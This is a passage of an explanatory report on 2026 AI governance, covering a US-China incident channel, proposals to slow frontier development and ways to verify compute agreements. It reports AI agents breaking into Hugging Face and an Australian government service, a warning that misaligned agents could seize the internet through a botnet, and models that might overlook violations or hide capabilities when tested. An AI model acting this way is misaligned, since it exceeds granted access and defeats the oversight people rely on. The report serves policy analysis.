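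These positions are compatible if the incident channel is only for emergencies. A government can agree to warn a rival about an accident without sharing its research or slowing its companies. Bessent's record fits this reading, since he negotiated the channel in the same month that he ruled out a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join one.

### November in Shenzhen

Bessent described broader talks in a speech on 10 November, before Trump's next meeting with Xi. He expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology and to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

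This was the first public sign that the dialogue might deal with testing, which is central to alignment oversight. In the terms used by Bucknall and colleagues, the plan would be low-risk if officials worked on protocols, such as by comparing how long they test models and who must approve a release. It would be fairly risky if they shared evaluation methods, such as techniques for getting a model to do its best at hacking, because a rival could use these to build better models. China's public summary of the September agreement doesn't mention testing.

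Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump called for cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

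The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. The pledge would also do less for alignment than it seems to, because it would still allow an officer to approve an attack on the advice of a misaligned model.

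BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on managing AI safety and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails, so the claim that the leaders agreed on them needs better support.

It isn't clear whether the promised November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no date for it. A week later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. No public report of a session had appeared by 5 December. Officials may have met privately, postponed the exchange or counted the leaders' conversation as fulfilling it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

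Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

### What an incident channel needs

The first requirement is a threshold for which incidents call for an alert. The American proposal referred to threats to national security, and Bessent has since spoken of "serious incidents", but neither government has published a definition. A threshold based on damage would be the easiest to agree on, but it would miss many of the events that matter most for alignment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the damage was limited and fell mainly on American companies, so a damage rule might not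 have required a warning to China. A rule based on behaviour, such as one requiring an alert whenever a model gains unauthorised access to systems outside its developer, would have covered it.

Behaviour rules also have a drawback. They produce more alerts, and a rival can learn something from each alert about how advanced the sender's models are. A government that fears revealing this will be tempted to decide that an incident falls just short of the threshold.

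The channel also needs round-the-clock staff who speak both languages and understand the technology well enough to explain what a model did. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements don't specify who would do this job. On the American side, it might fall to the Treasury, which led the negotiations, or to the Commerce Department, whose testers at CAISI know the models best.

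Those officials would need the authority to send an alert without waiting days for approval from the top, and to get the facts from companies. Getting the facts may be harder. California requires incident reports, and New York will from January, but those reports go to the states, and no federal law requires any. An American duty officer could therefore have a reliable line to Beijing but no information to send. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, identifies companies as a missing element of the scheme.

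Finally, the side receiving an alert needs to know how to respond. It might have to acknowledge the alert within an hour, report whether its own systems are affected, and hold off on retaliation while the two sides establish what happened. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Neither government has said what an alert would oblige the other to do.

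*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in October that the November talks settle the same issues: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also proposed a common scale for grading risks, since the two countries can't agree to report "major" risks until they agree on what counts as major. The account cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that both sides planned to take up specific problems in November. This suggests that details were missing from the public record because the governments hadn't agreed on them, at least as of October, and not because they were keeping them secret.

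### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Commentators often compare the channel to the hotline between Moscow and Washington. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand, and operators staffed it day and night.

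In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help its crew. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. An AI channel could be used in a similar way. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a quick message that it was an accident might prevent a counterattack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University points out that such a channel requires no strategic trust, only that both sides recognise they are vulnerable.

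The comparison with the missile hotline fails in several ways. Governments controlled their own missiles, so a leader who received a message could usually find out whether it was true. AI incidents begin in private companies, so the government may not know about them, and sometimes the company doesn't either, as was the case at first with OpenAI in July. The hotline sped up communication, but the main delay with AI is likely to be in detecting the incident.

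Reassurance is also harder to believe, because a state that had deliberately launched a cyberattack would have an incentive to blame a runaway model. The victim would therefore want proof, such as records of what the agents did and why, but those records could reveal how the company trains its models. Johnson did not have this problem because Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went.

A better precedent may be a less famous agreement from 1971, under which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The agreement set a threshold for notification and obliged the country that owned the weapon to make every effort to make it harmless. The hotline between the two countries had already existed for eight years, so it is not unusual for a communication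 line to come before the rules for using it. But nuclear weapons changed slowly enough in those years for the rules to catch up.

China's record with hotlines is another reason for caution. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases a channel existed and Beijing chose not to use it, perhaps because its leaders wanted to settle their own position first. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which might help if it includes a duty to answer.

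### The Manchester Compact and other states

A channel between two governments leaves out everyone else an incident might affect. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia has no seat in the US-China dialogue, and neither government has promised to pass warnings on to third countries.

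On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027, according to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 is a better forum for this than a meeting of allies because it includes both the United States and China.

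The parts on disclosure and independent checks would matter most for alignment oversight, because they could give testers information that companies now release only voluntarily. Washington is also most likely to resist these parts. The G20 works by consensus, so either rival could weaken the text until it resembled earlier summit declarations. Burnham's position would be stronger if Britain had its own law, but he has indicated that international principles should come first.

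Other states can do some of this safety work without waiting for the United States and China. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested both American and Chinese models, and few other organisations have the skills and standing to do that. Britain and Singapore have each built evaluation software, which the network of safety institutes used in its joint testing trial. Any country can adopt such tools and publish what it finds about the models its citizens use.

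Larger markets can require more of foreign developers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. If Britain, Japan, Australia and others asked for the same report in the same format, a developer could write it once for all of them, and would lose more customers by refusing. Foreign market rules still couldn't easily cover models that a company uses only internally in California or Beijing.

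## Proposals to slow development by agreement

The summit declarations and the US-China incident channel do not limit how fast developers can build AI. In 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies proposed agreements that would. The mildest proposal would only prepare the means to slow down, while the strictest would ban large training runs worldwide.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

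On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement asking the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the text and lists the best-known signatories, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

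One count that evening found 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind. That was about 10, 3 and 2 percent of their employees, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. The statement is good evidence of worry among senior researchers, but it doesn't show what most staff think.

The government could grant the request without anyone having to slow down. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools for pacing, and several argued that nobody could build them quickly once an emergency had started. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. The modest request also made the statement easier to sign, because people who disagree about whether or when to slow down could still support preparing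 for it.

The signatories would use any time gained to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, found this much too weak and asked how oversight would solve the problem. His point has some force, because discovering that a model is deceptive doesn't make it honest. But developers can't correct a fault they don't know about. One DeepMind signatory said they wanted the time because researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

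Anthropic had already gone a little further on 4 June, when, according to Axios, it became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

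By pacing, he doesn't mean halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and METR's staff arrived in October.
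2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

The first step supports the other two, because a company's promise to develop AI slowly is worth little if nobody outside the company can see how fast it is working.

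Amodei would use the extra time to study alignment faults, such as deception, that current models show. He thinks the pause campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

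If China doesn't join, Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the measures Amodei recommends for protecting that lead: refusing to sell China AI chips or the equipment to make them, cracking down on unauthorised distillation, and improving security at American companies.

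This limit is hard to reconcile with the year or two Amodei wants. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. Its companies could stop for eight months, or work at half speed for 16, before Chinese developers caught up. Either way, alignment researchers would gain only eight months. The measured lead is four to eight months, so the second step alone can't provide a year. Slower American releases would give Chinese developers less to copy, and chip controls might widen the gap, so the possible delay could be somewhat longer. But Amodei's plan probably needs China to take part to work as he hopes.

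On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors without people), and pacing the frontier. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would also keep companies liable for harm even when they comply, a position Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

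Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China. The two positions are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Amodei expects far too much from an American slowdown. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. If he is right, safety requires an agreement with China, whereas if Amodei is right,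 an agreement is more of an extra precaution. Nobody has a method for estimating how long alignment will take, so for now the disagreement rests on judgment.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 as a scenario that runs to 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

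In one scenario, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 American election, and the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. From 2030 to 2035 they let AI advance only to the level of top human experts. They then pause until 2040 to improve alignment and safety methods, before letting development continue towards superintelligence.

The agreement would start with the United States and China and later include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing, with no world regulator.

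The plan also covers what happens if the deal breaks down. Chips that a country had added since the agreement would give it a head start in a renewed race, so its rival would be able to destroy them using kill switches built into the data centres. Alternatively, each country could build its new data centres near its rival, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without bombing the other's territory. Each government would then know that it would lose its new chips if it cheated. But any government that agreed would be putting a valuable part of its economy where its rival could destroy it, and it would have to trust that neither a hacker nor a misaligned AI could get at the kill switches.

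*A short summary of AI 2040* explains that the treaty would slow the race while still advancing research into aligning and controlling AI. The countries would also share research data. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope behind such openness in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If a Chinese company found that a training method made its models deceptive, American companies could drop the method before their own models became deceptive. Letting AI advance to expert level before pausing also partly answers Pachocki's concern that alignment research depends on progress in AI, because researchers would have stronger systems to study.

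The expert-level ceiling may be hard to apply. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing people in one domain after another, so a model could already be above the ceiling in mathematics and well below it in running a factory. The governments would have to decide which abilities counted, and each would want to exempt the ones it was best at. The date is also a weakness, because an agreement in 2029 would come only a year before superintelligence in the group's own scenario. That leaves almost no room for the treaty to be late or the technology to advance faster than expected.

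Lifland now wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This is riskier than Plan A because the pause would begin before China had promised anything. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, two years before they agreed on a treaty. With an American lead of four to eight months in AI, talks would have to go much faster than that.

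Scott Alexander helped write Plan A. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he challenges critics to ask whether the politicians they prefer have any vision of where AI development ends up. The question is fair, but governments might not adopt even the most complete plan available.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI presented the most far-reaching proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances in AI while people kept using today's safe applications. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

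The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. California's SB 53 only begins to apply at 10²⁶, a hundred times the draft's limit. Outside estimates put the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at roughly 20 times the limit.

A compute limit weakens as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, then after seven years a training run at the limit would produce a model that takes 128 times as much compute today. The draft therefore also bans research towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

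That prohibition is the most difficult part for alignment research. Researchers could keep studying existing models and small new ones, but some alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make AI more capable. Officials would have to decide whether to permit the next such method, and a cautious one might forbid it. The ban also covers work in universities and private notebooks, where governments have less experience enforcing limits than they do with large machines.

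The agreement has no end date and would last until people agreed that AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Those advances make the lack of political will a more serious problem, since each year of delay would leave more capable methods and models in circulation before the limits took effect.

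The proposals' main terms are as follows:

| | Who is bound | What is limited | What ends the limit | How the time helps alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Left open | Stronger oversight and security |
| Amodei's plan | Companies in democracies, then China if possible | The rate of "unchecked" progress | Evaluators' confirmation, or the end of the lead if China stays out | A year or two of work on current models |
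| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Capability, up to the level of top experts and then no further | A planned restart in 2040 | About ten years of research with shared data |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training compute and research towards superintelligence | Development no longer being dangerous | Research on existing and small models |

### Whether slowing down helps China

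Two of Amodei's rivals quickly responded favorably to his essay. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering a slower pace (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But within days, President Trump had called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

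Trump's claim is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, which China could use to catch up, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model. The claim applies to Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards. It is much weaker against Amodei's second step, which would shrink the US lead but stop before China overtook, provided that officials could measure the lead well enough to know when to stop. The available estimates differ by months and leave out unreleased models. The claim mostly doesn't apply to Plan A or MIRI's draft, because both would bind China too, and it doesn't apply to the employees' statement, because that doesn't slow anyone.

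Nvidia also dissented. A limit on compute would cut directly into its sales, so its opposition was predictable, although that doesn't make it wrong.

David Sacks replied instead that the companies are free to slow themselves down. This is true, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. A company's willingness to limit itself is also a useful test of whether it is sincere in asking for limits on everyone. But the employees' complaint was that no company can keep up a slowdown alone for long, and Gan's model suggests that doing so would achieve little.

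### China's charge of containment

Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal an American containment strategy. Two days before he published his essay, Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology.

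The charge partly fits Amodei's plan. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he intends the United States to keep its lead throughout. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as an invitation to slow down while remaining behind. Shultz adds that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about alignment.

The charge applies less to Plan A because its limits would be the same for both countries, and the United States would probably lose much of its lead by sharing research data. These terms might make the plan easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

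Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress to encourage a mutual deal, in which the United States would give up the throttling in exchange for pacing. A threat might work where an appeal would not, because China would be worse off if it refused. It would also seem to confirm what Chinese state media say about American motives. Thorbecke instead recommends keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest and aiming only for each side to see what the other fears and how it is managing the danger.

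European governments responded that halting AI was not an option. That objection applies to Plan A's pause and MIRI's draft, but not to Amodei, who had not proposed a halt. Europe has few frontier developers, but an agreement covering the chip supply chain would need the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Whether the leading companies want protection

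Another objection is that the companies calling for a slowdown would profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

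Parts of the plan would favour large companies. Embedded evaluators and audits cost a developer roughly the same however many customers it has, so they burden small firms more. A rule that slowed everyone equally would also preserve the current ranking of developers. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The support of rivals is evidence against a simple version of the charge, since Altman and Musk would have little reason to back a scheme that locked in Anthropic's advantage over them. However, a company that is behind can also gain if the leader slows down. It matters more who writes the limits. If the leading companies set them in private, they could choose the limits that hurt their competitors most. A legislature could exempt developers below the frontier and let outside testers, rather than the companies, decide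 when a model is safe enough. Karpf's objection is a poor argument against slowing down but a good one for such a law, and Amodei asked for legislation in November.

### Antitrust law

American law makes it risky for the companies to set limits among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release products later or improve them more slowly looks a lot like one to restrict output. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, a claim very close to the argument for slowing AI development jointly.

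*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed would pause related work and notify the others, who would pause as well. They would analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume once these met a safety threshold. The paper identifies antitrust law as one of the main obstacles, at least when developers agree on the pause among themselves. A law requiring each developer to pause would avoid this obstacle.

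A company that slows down for its own reasons breaks no antitrust law, even if its rivals do the same. Companies may also jointly petition the government for limits, as the employees' statement did. The legal risk arises when companies promise each other to hold back. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, said he expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues.

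The companies' risk depends on what they agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting deception is less risky than agreeing to a common limit on the pace of development, because it doesn't require them to delay anything.

The government could help by exempting joint safety work from antitrust law or by issuing guidance. An exemption could shelter companies that used safety as an excuse to divide up the market. In guidance, the government could specify which exchanges of information it considers lawful, and that may be enough for companies to share test results and incident reports. But guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who can also sue under federal antitrust law, so it offers much less protection for an agreement on the speed of development.

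New York legislators have called for the laboratories to negotiate a framework jointly, but their request doesn't make the resulting agreement lawful. A state can shield a private agreement from federal antitrust law only if the agreement carries out a clearly stated state policy and state officials actively supervise it. New York would therefore have to pass a law and appoint people to oversee the agreed limits. Congress could exempt an agreement nationwide with less legal doubt, or impose the limits directly. Either step by Congress would cover only American developers, and a slowdown longer than their lead over Chinese developers would still need China's agreement.

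## Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

Neither the United States nor China would hold back for long if it couldn't tell whether the other was cheating. The agreements they can make therefore depend partly on what each can verify.

### What there is to check

Inspectors would have to track AI chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs on those chips, and the research that makes training more efficient. Large data centres are easy to find because satellites can see them and they use a lot of electricity. Training is harder to recognise because the same chips also run finished models for customers. Research can be almost invisible. Detection also depends on how many chips are used. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a finished model can run on a handful.

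In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which agreements states could verify under unfavourable conditions. They assumed that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses of AI. Even so, they concluded that rules about computing in data centres, which nobody can verify today, could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

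### Declarations and chip counts

Each country would start by declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are. The other could compare the declaration with manufacturing and sales records, which is practical because only a few factories make advanced chips. This works well for new chips but less well for those already sold. Smuggled chips leave no proper records, and Barnett warns that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

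Small errors in the count can matter a lot. Suppose a country declares 950,000 chips and the records suggest it has a million. The declaration would cover 95 percent of the chips, but the missing 50,000 could be enough to train a frontier model.

MIRI's draft agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies. Governments already have much of the information needed for a rough count of chips, but no agreement obliges the United States or China to declare its chips to the other.

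### Inspection

Inspectors can confirm that a declared data centre holds the declared chips and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. But they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, or inspect a site they don't know about.

Other fields offer good precedents for inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how well these inspections would work against a major power.

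States have no system for checking that a rival keeps an agreement on AI. The simplest system would need no new technology. Each side could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end the useful work those chips do.

### Monitoring built into hardware

Inspectors need equipment that can distinguish permitted work from forbidden work if the chips are to keep running. Some of this equipment could be built into the chips. Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which seals off a calculation from outsiders and can prove which program ran. Chips could also report their location.

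Harack and colleagues expect it to take several years for enough chips with new features of this kind to enter use. Adding the features might also require cooperation from both Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Each government would also worry that the other had hidden something in the design, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

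Separate devices, for example in the cables and switches that connect the chips, avoid much of this problem. They don't have to be fast, so the two countries could build them together with older manufacturing methods that both can inspect. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work to develop and install, but say the cost and difficulty of large-scale use are unknown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also examines limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would hinder large training runs more than ordinary use.

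None of this equipment can monitor chips that don't have it installed. Someone might also disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work, so the devices would have to withstand attacks by a state that owns the building they are in.

### Records of computing work

A record of what the chips did would let inspectors check a training run after it finished. But a full record contains the model and the method for making it, which no country would hand to a rival.

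Harack and colleagues propose a way round this using cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but if anyone changes the file, the string no longer matches. The check would work as follows:

1. While the chips run, the monitoring hardware produces commitments for the code, the data and the model, and the other country receives them.
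2. The country under inspection later sends the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and run the other country's tests on them.
4. Only the result comes out, for example that the run stayed below 10²⁴ calculations.

Such a system would catch a country that trained a larger model than it declared, or that falsified its records afterwards, but it would miss work on undeclared chips. It would also detect only what it tests for, and testing the size of a training run can't establish whether the resulting model is aligned. Commitments and confidential computing exist, but the neutral data centre doesn't, and its designers would have to protect it from the two most capable intelligence services in the world.

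### National intelligence and whistleblowers

Governments don't need a rival's permission to use satellites, study electricity use, follow payments, intercept messages or recruit spies. These are the most developed methods of checking and the best way to find a large undeclared site. Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, accepted such monitoring and banned interference with it. But intelligence agencies can't reliably follow the details of every calculation in a rival's data centres, and a few dozen chips in an office building are very hard to find.

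The people working on a secret project may be the only ones who can reveal it. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter for frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a government might struggle to recruit many of the best ones without others noticing. He suggests secure reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. One model for the rewards is the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

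California protects AI company employees who report dangers, but there is no international channel for reporting a secret state project. An engineer who told a rival government about one would risk prosecution for espionage. Whistleblowing will also become less useful if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a secret project is doing.

### Why research is harder to watch than training

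Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft, examines 28 ways to verify a ban on research like the one it contains.

The main problem is that testing a new idea can take very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the improvements. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A secret group could work within the draft's 16-chip allowance without breaking any rule about hardware.

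Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a group doing secret research would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster, and the big clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could require developers to submit the code for every large training run, then check it, preferably automatically, for methods that nobody had published or declared. If a group had secretly found a better way to train models, inspectors would catch it when it tried to use the method on a monitored cluster. Secret research could still continue, but its results would be much less useful.

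AI could do much of the checking inside companies that have declared themselves. It could read code and experiment logs and report only likely violations, so human inspectors would see few secrets. But the checking system would have to be trustworthy. A misaligned model might overlook violations, and a user might trick it into doing so. Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvements, but some models recognise tests and might hide what they can do.

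Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, particularly once AI can do research without people, because a hidden cluster could then run both the experiments and the AI "researchers" that design them. He guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

He also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is serious because the proposals include monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviews and sting operations.

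### When proof of compliance helps an enemy

States spend enormous sums on weapons even when both sides would be better off agreeing to have fewer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but refuses because inspectors who can see everything also learn how to attack it. On this account, each side's fear that the other would cheat is only part of the explanation.

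In their model, an agreement is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information against its rival than keep the deal. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 60 percent chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 40 percent chance would expose the inspected country's defences. No level of inspection then meets both conditions, even if neither side wants to cheat. A new method that could reach 70 percent before exposing the defences would make an agreement possible.

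Iraq is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It obstructed inspections anyway. The office in charge of hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

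Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep count without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

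AI is more like aircraft than battleships because the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model. A data centre may also hold a company's model weights, its training methods and a government's secret work. An inspector who reads enough code to confirm that a training run is legal may also learn how to copy it.

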